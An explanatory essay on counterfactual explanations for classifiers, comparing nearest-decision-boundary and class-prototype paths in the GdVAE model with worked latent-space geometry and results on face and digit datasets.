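# Local and global counterfactual explanations: the nearest decision boundary and the class prototype

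## What a counterfactual explanation is, and two ways to choose one

A counterfactual explanation explains a classifier's decision by showing how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", or photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". The explanation is an altered input that the classifier puts into another class, which a person can compare with the original. More than a hundred methods for producing such inputs existed when Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) wrote *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*.

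*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a loan example that later papers have reused in many versions. A bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This explanation describes only how the outcome depends on facts outside the program, so the applicant doesn't need to understand the program itself, which may hold millions of interlocking numbers that no applicant could follow. Wachter and colleagues wanted this kind of explanation because a refused applicant can use it to contest the decision or to get a better one next time.

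A counterfactual explanation describes only how the classifier behaves. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. "He would have trusted her less if she had been born in June" correctly explains his trust in a Capricorn woman, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, a correct counterfactual explanation of a bank's classifier can be useless for understanding who repays loans.

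### Many altered inputs for one decision

An income of £45,000 is one of many possible answers, and £60,000 would presumably have worked too. The applicant could also have changed the request. In a version of the example from Delaney and colleagues, an automated system refuses a loan of $5,000 over two years but would have granted $4,500 over one year. Combining a change in income with a change in the request would also work.

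A photograph has far more possible counterfactuals. Suppose a classifier labels a face "not smiling". Slightly raising the corners of the mouth may flip the label, and so may adding a broad grin or pasting a different person's smiling face over the original. A change to the pixels too faint for anyone to see can also flip it. Researchers use such changes, called adversarial perturbations, to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues point out that the search for them is the search for a counterfactual "by a different name". The classifier assigns all these altered faces to the desired class, so a method needs another rule for choosing one.

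A classifier with two classes can compute a single number, the score, written f(z). A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The points where the score is zero, so that neither class is assigned, make up the decision boundary. If an application consisted only of an income and a loan amount, each application would be a dot on graph paper and the boundary would be a line across it. Every possible counterfactual explanation of a refusal lies on the other side of that line from the refused application. Choosing one means choosing where to cross the line and how far past it to go.

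A photograph has too many pixel values to plot on graph paper, and most random settings of those pixels are noise. Many methods therefore work with a compressed version. One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers, which is a point in the latent space. Another network, the decoder, rebuilds an image from such a point. After training on many photographs, nearby points usually decode into similar faces, so a small move can change a mouth instead of adding specks across the picture. In f(z), z is a point in this space.

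The latent space also lets us define a typical member of a class, the class prototype, usually as the mean position of the class's members. The data may contain no photograph at that position, but the decoder can still generate the corresponding face.

### The smallest change

One rule is to choose the altered input that differs least from the original. This input lies at the point on the decision boundary nearest the original, or just past it.

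The idea behind this rule appears earlier in philosophy, in David Lewis's "closest possible world." To judge whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we imagine a situation much like the actual one except for the striking, and we leave out situations in which the room also lacks oxygen. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) counts "if A were true, C would be true" as true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. It is also trivially true when A is impossible. Closer means more similar overall, after weighing all the similarities and differences.

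Explanation methods for classifiers follow Lewis more loosely than the frequent citations of him suggest. Under his rule, one starts from a supposition and asks what would follow from it. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is true under this rule, but so is the same sentence with £60,000, if the classifier would have approved that too. The rule doesn't favour one true counterfactual over another. Designers of explanation methods use closeness differently, fixing the outcome and searching for the nearest input that produces it. They prefer the nearest for practical reasons, because it isolates the smallest change that would have got the applicant the loan. Wachter and colleagues describe their procedure as nearer in execution to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which one sets chosen variables directly to new values.

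The method does inherit Lewis's hardest problem, which is specifying the respects in which the two worlds should be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of New York and San Francisco, which are similar in cost of living but not in climate. It also describes an objection by Kit Fine. Suppose Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does, so overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Lewis later replied by ranking which similarities matter most, but critics found counterexamples to that too.

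Lewis accepted some vagueness here and thought that a correct theory should keep it. But a program needs an exact formula for distance, and a different formula may make a different altered input the nearest. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether £5,000 more income is a bigger change than one more year in the same job, because the classifier doesn't determine this. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that this decision has ethical consequences which no psychological theory of how people imagine alternatives can settle. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the particular case. They add that several different nearby counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, which may depend on something the applicant can't change.

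### A step toward the typical

The other rule is to move the input straight toward the prototype of the opposing class. It follows an older practice of explaining a class through clear examples. Someone who wants to know what counts as a smile learns more from an obvious smile than from a doubtful one, and a face that has only just crossed the boundary is doubtful almost by definition. Delaney and colleagues make this criticism of smallest-change methods, whose counterfactuals are often representative of neither the new class nor the old one. They also describe researchers who prefer to explain a class through its most representative members.

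Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, build both rules into one image classifier. They call the smallest change "local" and the move toward the prototype "global". The user sets how confident the classifier should be in the new class, which determines how far along the path the altered image lies. It may lie at the decision boundary or well beyond it. On the global path, altered versions of different faces look more alike the further they move, because they all move toward the same prototype. Haselhoff and colleagues justify the local path on the grounds that it stays faithful to the individual image, and the global path on the grounds that it shows how the model treats a whole class.

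How much a prototype can reveal about a model depends on where the prototype comes from. The classifier of Haselhoff and colleagues decides by comparing an input with one prototype per class, so the prototype is part of the decision. An average of the smiling photographs, computed afterwards for a classifier that never used it, would mainly show what the data look like.

### Three meanings of "global"

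The word "global" causes trouble in this literature, because authors attach it to different things.

Haselhoff and colleagues use "global" to mean that the paths share an end point. The paths from a thousand unsmiling faces all lead toward one smiling prototype. Their directions differ because each path starts from a different face, just as people standing around a field must walk in different directions to reach the same tree.

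In *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024), a global counterfactual explanation is a single vector, such as "£8,000 more income and a smaller loan", added to every input. Because all applicants move in the same direction by the same amount, they finish as far apart as they started. A group-wise version uses a separate vector for each subgroup.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a counterfactual explanation that applies to a whole class and doesn't refer to any individual input. Their example is a small classifier that picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On hot days it picks the beach, whatever the friend likes. It picks the mountain on a mild day for a climber and on a freezing day for a skier. In all other cases it picks the cinema. The statement "If it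 were not hot, it would not be the beach" is therefore true of the whole beach class.

An explanation can also apply to only a single case. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading is assigned the cinema, and changing "reading" to "skiing" would change the outcome to the mountain. This explanation is correct for that friend on that day, but it doesn't hold for the whole class, because a skier is also assigned the cinema on a mild day. According to Amgoud and Cooper's analysis, the usual distance-based methods all produce this weaker kind of explanation.

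Class-level statements also have limits. The mountain class has no value whose absence alone would rule it out, because its two cases (mild with climbing, freezing with skiing) have no value in common. Some values, such as a hot day, do exclude the mountain when present. But Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always supply a non-empty explanation, give the same explanations to every member of a class, and guarantee that each explanation contains only values new to the input. For example, if the members of a class together have every possible value, then some member already has any value that a shared explanation names.

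How large the field appears depends on what "global" means, so two papers can both be right while giving different pictures of earlier work. Amgoud and Cooper find a single notable earlier contribution on global counterfactuals, whereas Furman and colleagues cite several global methods going back to 2020.

The prototype path is global only in that all paths to a class end at the same prototype. Its direction varies from input to input, so the inputs don't share a single change. Because each path also has to start from an input, it isn't a statement about the class as a whole. Haselhoff and colleagues also call the decoded prototype itself a global explanation, and it needs no input. However, a picture of a typical smile doesn't show which features the classifier requires.

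### Four standards for an altered input

A counterfactual explanation is valid if the classifier gives the altered input the desired class. If the classifier still refuses the application with the income raised to £45,000, the explanation is invalid. For a set of inputs, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines validity as the share for which the change works, so 97 successes in 100 attempts give a validity of 0.97.

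Proximity is how close the altered input stays to the original. Raising the corners of a person's mouth scores higher on proximity than replacing the person with a smiling stranger. The smallest-change rule maximizes proximity under whatever distance its designer chose, while the prototype path sacrifices some proximity to reach more typical cases.

Realism means that the altered input fits the distribution of the data. A loan application from a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment is unrealistic, even if it is very close to a real application. Many papers call this standard plausibility, though Delaney and colleagues show that researchers have also used "plausible" to mean close to the original or typical of the class. One way to measure realism, used in *Fair Recourse for All*, is to pass the altered input through an encoder and decoder trained on real data and measure how much the output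 differs from the input. A large difference suggests that the input is unrealistic, because the encoder and decoder are worse at reconstructing inputs unlike their training data.

An altered input can be close to the original without being realistic. The clearest example is the invisible pixel changes, which barely alter the image but which Wachter and colleagues suspect put it slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that it is at least as important for the altered input to come from a possible world as from a close one. A realistic change can also be impossible to make. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines plausibility as coming from the data and "thus" being achievable in real life, but achievability doesn't follow from coming from the data. An application identical to the refused one except that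 the applicant is ten years younger may look like many others in the bank's files, but the applicant can't make that change.

When the user asks for a particular degree of confidence, a counterfactual is consistent if the classifier's score is close to it. If the user requests a face classified as smiling with 90% confidence, an altered face that scores 88% is consistent, while one that scores 55% is valid but not consistent. The score can differ from the request even when the arithmetic in latent space is exact. The method picks a latent point with the requested score and the decoder turns it into an image, but when that image is classified, the encoder may map it to a somewhat different point.

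## Both paths computed in one classifier: the geometry

Haselhoff and colleagues compute both kinds of path in one image classifier, the GdVAE. Its decision boundary is flat in latent space, so both paths have exact formulas that can be worked out by hand. The formulas show how much of the difference between the paths comes from the choice of distance.

### From a photograph to a score

GdVAE is short for Gaussian discriminant variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns each photograph into a small cloud of possible latent points, with a centre and a spread along each coordinate. During training, the program draws a point from the cloud and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from it. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt photograph and the original, and between the cloud and a reference distribution. The second penalty keeps the clouds from drifting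 apart, so that a point between two training photographs still decodes into something like a face. For small colour photographs of faces, the GdVAE compresses 12,288 pixel values into 64 numbers.

In the GdVAE, each class has its own reference distribution. A small extra network takes only a class label, such as "smiling", and outputs a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) with a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate. The mean is the class prototype. This network trains together with the encoder and decoder. Part of the training objective rewards correct classification, which pushes the prototypes toward positions that separate the classes.

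The classifier needs no further parameters. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class given a latent point z is proportional to the height of that class's Gaussian at z times the class's frequency. The encoder takes the class label as an input, but a new photograph has no label, so the program uses the overall class frequencies as its first guess. It draws 20 candidate points, classifies them and averages the resulting probabilities to get a better guess, then repeats the procedure with that guess. Haselhoff and colleagues found that three rounds were enough.

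Call the original class c and the opposing class k, with prototypes μ_c and μ_k. Suppose both Gaussians have the same covariance matrix Σ, which in the GdVAE is just a list of variances, one for each coordinate. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Gaussian's height at z is

−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The product without the −½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the prototype. It is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance in that coordinate, so a gap of 2 counts for less in a coordinate where members of the class vary a lot.

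The score f(z) is the log of the ratio between the two class probabilities. Subtracting one logarithm from the other removes the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for both classes, and everything left is linear in z:

f(z) = w·z + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_k).

The constant b depends on the prototypes' positions and on how common each class is. A score of 0 means the classes are equally likely, and a score of 3 means the probability of class c is about 95%.

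Let the latent space have two coordinates with variances 4 and 1, let the prototypes be μ_c = (2, 1) and μ_k = (−2, −1), and let the classes be equally common. Dividing each coordinate of μ_c − μ_k = (4, 2) by its variance gives w = (1, 2), and b is zero because the prototypes lie symmetrically around the origin. So f(z) = z₁ + 2z₂. An input at (4, 1) has a score of 6, or odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of class c.

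### The nearest point with a requested score

The program converts the user's requested probability into a target score δ. A probability of 50% gives δ = 0, and a negative δ puts the altered image inside the opposing class. The nearest-boundary rule selects the point z' closest to z among all points with f(z') = δ.

A circle growing around the input first touches the boundary line at the point nearest the input, and the straight path to that point meets the line at a right angle. If the distance gives less weight to steps in one direction than in another, the growing shape is an ellipse and touches the line at a different point.

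A calculation with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising something under a constraint, gives the exact answer. Let V be the matrix that defines the distance, so that the squared distance is (z' − z)ᵀV(z' − z). For the ordinary Euclidean distance V is the identity matrix, and for the Mahalanobis distance it is Σ⁻¹. We add the constraint, multiplied by an unknown number λ, to the quantity we want to minimise:

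(z' − z)ᵀ V (z' − z) + λ(f(z') − δ).

At the minimum the derivative with respect to z' is zero, so 2V(z' − z) + λw = 0. The step z' − z must therefore be some multiple of V⁻¹w. Call this direction d and the multiple κ:

z' = z + κd, with κ = (δ − f(z)) / (w·d).

The constraint determines κ. A step of κd changes the score by κ(w·d), and this change must equal δ − f(z), so κ = (δ − f(z))/(w·d). The direction d is w for the Euclidean distance and Σw for the Mahalanobis distance. The minimum is unique because the squared distance is strictly convex and the constraint is linear.

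In the example, the Euclidean direction is (1, 2). The score has to fall by 6 and w·d is 5, so κ = −1.2 and the boundary point is (2.8, −1.4). The Mahalanobis direction is (4, 2), which gives κ = −0.75 and the boundary point (1, −0.5). Both values of κ are negative because both directions point toward class c and the path has to lead away from it.

Neither w nor Σw depends on the input, so the nearest-boundary paths of all faces are parallel in latent space, and only their length varies with the score. The "global" rule gives each input its own direction there, so "local" is a slightly odd name for the nearest-boundary rule. After decoding, though, the same latent step can produce different pixel changes on different faces.

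### The route to the prototype

For the prototype path, Haselhoff and colleagues keep the formula for κ but change the direction to d = μ_k − z. This path involves no minimisation, and κ is the fraction of the way to the prototype that the altered input has moved. The direction from (4, 1) is (−6, −2). The score must fall by 6 to reach the boundary and would fall by 10 over the full distance to the prototype, so the path reaches the boundary after 60% of the way, at (0.4, −0.2).

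| Path from (4, 1) | Direction d | κ | Boundary point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest boundary, Euclidean | (1, 2) | −1.2 | (2.8, −1.4) | 2.68 | 2.47 |
| Nearest boundary, Mahalanobis | (4, 2) | −0.75 | (1, −0.5) | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Prototype | (−6, −2) | 0.6 | (0.4, −0.2) | 3.79 | 2.16 |

Now add a second input at (0, 3), which also has a score of 6. The two inputs are 4.47 apart. Under either nearest-boundary rule both inputs take exactly the same step, so they arrive at the boundary still 4.47 apart. On the prototype path they arrive only 1.79 apart. The reason is clearest if we rewrite the formula as

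z' = (1 − κ)z + κμ_k.

The altered input is a mixture of the original and the prototype. With κ = 0.6, the original makes up 40% of the mixture, and the gap between the two inputs also shrinks to 40% of its size. If the user asks for more confidence in the new class, κ rises and less of the original remains. This is why altered versions of different faces look more and more alike along this path.

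At κ = 1 every input is at the prototype. In the example the prototype has a score of −4, which means 98.2% for class k. A user who requests 99% therefore gets κ = 1.06, which moves the input slightly past the prototype. So the most typical member of a class isn't the one the classifier places there with the most confidence. With a linear score, no input has the highest confidence, because confidence keeps rising as the input moves further in the same direction.

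The prototype can lie on the wrong side of the boundary. If class c were more than about 55 times as common as class k, the constant b would shift the boundary past μ_k, and the classifier would assign k's prototype to c. A path that stopped at the prototype would then never change the decision.

### What the choice of distance does

The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a change of units. In the example, halving the first coordinate gives both coordinates a variance of 1. If we then find the Euclidean nearest point and convert back to the original units, we get (1, −0.5), the Mahalanobis answer. The Euclidean answer therefore depends on the units the encoder happens to use for each latent coordinate, while the Mahalanobis answer doesn't. The prototype path doesn't either, because a straight line between two points stays the same line when the units change.

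A further fact follows from the formulas. Because w = Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_k), multiplying by Σ gives

Σw = μ_c − μ_k.

The Mahalanobis nearest-boundary path always runs parallel to the line between the two prototypes. An input that sits on its own class's prototype would therefore follow the same route under the Mahalanobis rule and the prototype rule. Other inputs follow different routes only because the prototype path also moves them sideways, toward the line that joins the prototypes. So the contrast between "local" and "global" depends partly on which distance is used. The prototype path from (4, 1) to the boundary is 2% longer than the shortest route under Mahalanobis distance and 41% longer than the shortest route under Euclidean distance.

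For the input at (0, 3), however, the direction to the prototype is (−2, −4), a multiple of w, so the prototype path follows the Euclidean nearest-boundary path. Both reach the boundary at (−1.2, 0.6), while the Mahalanobis rule gives the boundary point (−3, 1.5).

Haselhoff and colleagues argue that minimising a distance or heading straight for the prototype is the most effective way to stay within the data distribution. We can check this in the example by measuring how much of class k lies further from its prototype than the boundary point does. For the path from (4, 1), the share is about 5% with the Euclidean rule, 29% with the Mahalanobis rule and 35% with the prototype rule, so the Euclidean point would be unusual in either class. From (0, 3), the Mahalanobis point is the unusual one, with only 4% of the class further out, compared with 26% for the point that the other two rules share.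 Neither nearest-boundary rule therefore reliably stays among typical inputs. The prototype path does better here because it removes part of what made the input unusual, although it gave the less realistic pictures in the image tests.

The Mahalanobis rule therefore needs another justification, and the decoder's behavior provides one. If the encoder's cloud for a photograph is wide along one coordinate, training has required the decoder to rebuild roughly the same photograph from points far apart along that coordinate, so a long step there should hardly change the picture. Where the cloud is narrow, a short step may change it a good deal. Chadebec and Allassonnière (2022), in *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders*, therefore measure latent distance with the inverse of the cloud's covariance. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) gives a formula for the same connection,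 in which the cloud is narrow exactly in the directions where the decoder's output changes fast.

Each photograph's cloud has its own covariance, though, so this distance varies from place to place and the shortest path is generally curved. Chadebec and Allassonnière show such curved paths in a small latent space that they trained on pictures of rings and disks. To get a straight path, Haselhoff and colleagues replace these individual covariances with the single Σ that their classifier uses for both classes.

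This replacement is the weakest step in the argument, because the two covariances measure different things. The encoder's covariance measures how far a latent point can move while the picture stays much the same, whereas the class covariance measures how much smiling faces differ from one another. Hair colour, for example, may vary widely among smiling faces and also be conspicuous in the picture, in which case the class covariance would count a conspicuous change as a small one.

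Haselhoff and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that the encoder's distribution for each input lies close to the Gaussian of its class. Taken literally, this would give every smiling face the same distribution, and the decoder could not tell one person from another. But the formula only requires each input's distribution to have the same proportions as the class Gaussian. It can be much smaller, because multiplying Σ by a constant leaves the path unchanged. If the proportions differ, the straight path may no longer give the closest image, and Haselhoff and colleagues accept that a curved path might do better.

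They describe the faces that the two nearest-boundary rules produce as indistinguishable, and an image of the differences shows deviations of about 3% at most. Perhaps the trained model gave the coordinates similar variances. When all variances are equal, w and Σw point the same way and the two rules coincide. In the worked example the two directions are 37 degrees apart, which is why the table shows such different boundary points.

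### Reading the direction as a fact about the model or the data

Depending on the variances, the choice of distance can decide which features an explanation mentions at all. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier that receives measurements from two channels of a brain recording. The average of the first channel is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. The second channel has the same average in both classes and is useless on its own. But its noise is correlated with the noise in the first channel, so the classifier can use it to cancel some of that noise. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, w ∝ (1, 2). Adding the second channel raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

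The average member of the first class is at (1.5, 0). By the formulas above, the nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance is (1.2, −0.6), so the explanation would mainly be a change to the second channel. Multiplying the weights by the covariance, as Haufe and colleagues recommend for interpreting them, gives the direction (1, 0). The Mahalanobis path follows this direction to (0, 0) and does not change the second channel.

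In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) studied a similar two-feature problem. They found that whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance also changes the feature unrelated to the class. They warn that a reader may wrongly conclude that this feature is correlated with the classifier's decision, or even influences it.

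The warning is correct about correlation but overstated about influence. The second feature has a nonzero weight, so changing it while holding the first fixed changes the score. The Euclidean path correctly describes the classifier's formula and misleads only someone who takes it for a description of how the classes differ. The Mahalanobis path describes the data as the model has summarised them, because it follows the difference between the class means, but it can leave out a feature that strongly affects the classifier's score.

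This problem is milder in the GdVAE. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so a latent coordinate has zero weight exactly when the two prototypes have the same value for it. Both nearest-boundary rules therefore change the same coordinates, but in different proportions. In the worked example, the Euclidean rule changes the second coordinate twice as much as the first, while the Mahalanobis rule changes it half as much as the first.

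### Changes that leave the score alone

The prototype path can change coordinates that have no weight. Suppose the example had a third coordinate for hair colour, with a mean of 0 in both classes. Both prototypes then have the same value for hair colour, so its weight is zero and it has no effect on the score. If a face starts with a hair colour value of 3, both nearest-boundary rules leave it at 3. The prototype path moves every coordinate 60% of the way to the prototype by the time it reaches the boundary, so hair colour falls to 1.2. Someone who compares the two photographs will see the hair change along with the mouth and may well conclude that the classifier uses hair colour.

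The same thing happens less visibly in two dimensions. The full step from (4, 1) to the prototype is (−6, −2), and it splits into two parts:

(−6, −2) = (−2, −4) + (−4, 2).

The first part runs along w and accounts for the whole change in score, from 6 to −4. The second part leaves the score unchanged, because the first coordinate falls by 4 while the second, which has twice the weight, rises by 2. Taking 60% of the first part gives the Euclidean nearest-boundary step, which ends at (2.8, −1.4). Adding 60% of the second part moves the point along the boundary from there to (0.4, −0.2).

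The formulas also imply that a prototype path generally includes changes that are irrelevant to the classifier, mixed with the ones that flip the decision, and the final picture doesn't show which are which. The exception is an input like (0, 3), whose prototype happens to lie straight along w. The irrelevant changes show how the input differs from a typical member of the other class, but they aren't evidence that the classifier uses those features. This is a reason for caution when Haselhoff and colleagues infer a possible gender bias in a smile detector from its female-looking prototypes.

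How large the irrelevant part is depends once more on the distance. The split above separates the step into parts at right angles in the Euclidean sense. Under the Mahalanobis distance, the part that changes the score runs along Σw instead:

(−6, −2) = (−5, −2.5) + (−1, 0.5).

The score-neutral part is now only a quarter as long. In both versions, it has no effect on the score and would contain the whole change in hair colour. The versions differ in how they divide the two coordinates that the classifier uses, and nothing in the classifier determines which division is correct.

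### Where the formulas stop working

The boundary is flat because both classes are assumed to have the same covariance. The GdVAE's extra network could output different variances for each class, but Haselhoff and colleagues make it use one set for both when they want explanations. With different variances, the squared terms in the score no longer cancel, and the boundary curves. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, analyse how this curvature affects the search for the nearest point. With a flat boundary and the Euclidean distance, the problem is convex, so any point that can't be improved by a small adjustment is the best one overall. With a curved boundary this is no longer guaranteed, and a search may stop at a point that is closer than those around it but isn't the nearest overall. For two classes they give an equivalent problem that a standard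 solver can handle, but there is no longer a one-line formula.

In an extreme case, both classes have the same centre in a two-dimensional latent space, with a variance of 1 in each direction for class c and 4 for class k. If the classes are equally common, the boundary is a circle with a radius of about 1.9, with class c inside. An input at the centre has infinitely many nearest boundary points, one in every direction. The prototype of class k is also at the centre, inside the region of class c, so a straight path from any input classified as c to that prototype never changes the decision.

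Having more than two classes creates a second difficulty, even when the covariances are equal. Suppose the classifier sorts handwritten digits and we want to turn a 3 into an 8. A path that crosses the boundary between 3 and 8 may end at a point where the score for 5 is higher than either. To guarantee an 8, the altered input must satisfy one condition for each rival digit, and Artelt and Hammer write the problem in this form. The problem remains convex, but a single κ no longer solves it. Haselhoff and colleagues extend their method to several classes by swapping the scores of the original and desired classes. They acknowledge that this changes the class but doesn't necessarily produce the one the user asked for.

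Everything so far also assumes that the decoder and encoder undo each other, and any mismatch between them reduces consistency. Suppose the user requests the boundary and gets the image for (2.8, −1.4). If the encoder maps this image to (2.9, −1.2), the score is 0.5 instead of 0, and the classifier still assigns the original class a probability of 62%.

Haselhoff and colleagues reduce this mismatch during training. They generate altered images with random target probabilities between 5% and 95%, using the prototype path half the time and the Euclidean nearest-boundary path the other half. They then re-encode the images and penalise any difference from the intended latent distribution. Without the penalty, altered digits still tended to change class, but their confidence clustered near 0 and 1. Because the GdVAE trains on its own counterfactuals, the explanation method also shapes the classifier,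 which would be somewhat different without that training.

An earlier method called ECINN avoids the mismatch by using an invertible network, whose encoding can be reversed exactly. As Haselhoff and colleagues describe it, ECINN also assumes that the covariance is the identity matrix, which makes the Euclidean and Mahalanobis rules the same. However, it estimates its direction from class averages computed after training, so the path only approximates its classifier's decision rule, whereas the GdVAE's formula uses the same means as its classifier.

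The formulas assume that a single Gaussian describes each class well. Training encourages this, but as Chadebec and Allassonnière point out about variational autoencoders in general, nothing guarantees that the latent points will be distributed as the model assumes. For example, people write the digit 7 with or without a crossbar. If these two forms occupy separate regions of latent space, their mean lies between them, and the prototype may decode into a 7 with a faint half of a crossbar, which nobody would write. The score would still be exact and the path still straight, but the path would end in a region with hardly any data. Haselhoff and colleagues suggest that several prototypes per class might help. *ProtoGMVAE* takes up that idea, arguing that earlier prototype models of this family misrepresent how the training samples are distributed in latent space. It makes each prototype one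 component of a mixture of Gaussians that approximates this distribution.

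## A smile detector and a digit classifier: what the two paths showed

In 2024 Haselhoff and colleagues tested both paths on faces and handwritten digits. The faces came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "male", and the classifier had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. The digits were the zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard dataset. The networks were deliberately small. The face encoder had six layers and took images of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers trained each model four times from different random starting points to see how much the results varied by chance.

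For every test image, they requested 19 altered versions, setting the probability of the original class to 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. Nine of these versions stay in the original class, one falls on the boundary and nine move into the other class. The averages therefore describe the whole path, including the versions that never changed class.

### The measurements

To measure consistency, Haselhoff and colleagues computed the correlation between requested and actual confidence, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line. The correlation can be high even when most images score close to 0% or 100%, so they also divided the scale into 12 bands and counted how often the actual confidence fell in the requested band. Random guessing would succeed about 8% of the time.

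The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measured realism. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs turns the real and the altered images into lists of features. The FID measures how much the two sets differ in their average features and in how those features vary, so a lower number means more realistic images. Proximity was measured as the average squared difference between the pixels of the altered image and those of the original, multiplied by 100.

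| | Faces, nearest boundary | Faces, prototype | Digits, nearest boundary | Digits, prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with requested confidence | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Confidence in the requested band | 25.7% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 54.2% |
| FID | 85.6 | 128.9 | 89.9 | 125.5 |
| Pixel error from the original (×100) | 0.92 | 5.81 | 4.10 | 6.23 |

The nearest-boundary columns use the Mahalanobis distance. The Euclidean version gave almost the same results, but its images were slightly further from the originals, with a pixel error of 0.99 for faces and 4.58 for digits. For faces, this difference is larger than the variation between training runs and is in the direction expected from the argument about the decoder.

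### Why the prototype path is more consistent

The prototype path came closer to the requested confidence on both datasets. For faces, the root-mean-square error was 14 percentage points, compared with 19 on the nearest-boundary path. For digits, the errors were 7 and 9 points, respectively.

The likely reason lies in the step where the decoder generates the image and the encoder re-encodes it. On the nearest-boundary path, an altered face keeps almost all of the person's distinctive features, and the encoder has to detect a slight change to the mouth among them. On the prototype path, the altered faces become more alike, and the image changes much more for the same change in score. Both effects should make it easier for the encoder to recover the intended latent point.

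Comparing the methods by correlation alone would have missed much of the difference between them. C3LT, a rival method in which a neural network learns the route through latent space, reached a correlation of 0.90 on the faces, slightly above the prototype path. But only 11.8% of its images had a confidence in the requested band.

The two paths perform more similarly when the user only wants the decision to change. Haselhoff and colleagues tested this on all ten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The prototype path changed the predicted class for 100% of the digits and 97% of the photographs, while the nearest-boundary path did so for 99% and 89%. The researchers didn't measure how well either path meets a requested confidence when there are more than two classes.

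### Distance from the original

For faces, the pixel error on the prototype path is about six times that on the nearest-boundary path. This understates the contrast, because compressing and rebuilding a face adds error by itself. When Haselhoff and colleagues trained the same kind of model to classify gender, its rebuilt CelebA faces had a pixel error of 0.91 without alteration. Almost all of the 0.92 error on the nearest-boundary path could therefore be blur from compression. A smile occupies few pixels, so a small change to it hardly affects the average error, whereas the prototype path gradually replaces the whole person.

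For digits, the prototype path's error is only about one and a half times that of the path to the nearest decision boundary. Even the smallest change that turns a zero into a one requires redrawing most of the figure.

### Why heading for the centre did not keep the images realistic

For faces, the results support Haselhoff and colleagues' argument about realism only on the nearest-boundary path, which had the best FID of all the methods they compared. The prototype path had a worse FID than C3LT (101.5) and ECINN (95.4). It beat EBPE (192), a method that trains its own image generator, but EBPE had only 24 rounds of training. In a separate test with another classifier, training EBPE four times as long lowered its FID from 185 to 120.

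The argument fails for the prototype path because hardly any members of a class are near its centre. In the earlier example with two latent coordinates, about 39% of a class lies within a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from its prototype. The face model has 64 coordinates, and small deviations in many coordinates add up to a large distance. If the class is Gaussian, about 99.5% of its members lie at a distance between 6 and 10. An altered face halfway to the prototype is typically at a distance of 4 or 5, closer than almost any real face. Each of its features is ordinary, but few real faces are ordinary in every feature. The distances would be smaller if some coordinates didn't affect the decoder's output, but the centre would still be nearly empty unless most of them had no effect.

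Haselhoff and colleagues describe the prototype images as relatively blurred, as expected of an average. The prototype path is also designed to move all faces toward one prototype, so they vary less than real faces do, and this raises the FID even if every face is sharp. The gap between 85.6 and 128.9 therefore reflects both blur and lack of variety, and the FID doesn't separate them.

Digits pose a further problem because nobody writes a numeral halfway between 0 and 1, so an image classified with 50% confidence would be unlike anything in the data. On the prototype path, digits with a confidence between 10% and 90% had an FID of 140, compared with 127 for those with more extreme confidence. When Haselhoff and colleagues gave more weight to consistency in training, the digits matched the requested confidence better but became less realistic. They suggest this happened because more images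 then fell near the boundary, where real data are scarce. This explanation doesn't apply to faces, since people do half-smile. On the Euclidean nearest-boundary path, the FID for faces was about 86 in both confidence ranges.

### The smile prototypes that looked female

According to Haselhoff and colleagues, the smile classifier's decoded prototypes looked like female faces, a pattern that the nearest-boundary images didn't reveal. They concluded that female prototypes shape the classifier's decision, which might indicate a gender bias or an imbalance in the data. On their conference poster, they leave open whether the classifier or the dataset is biased.

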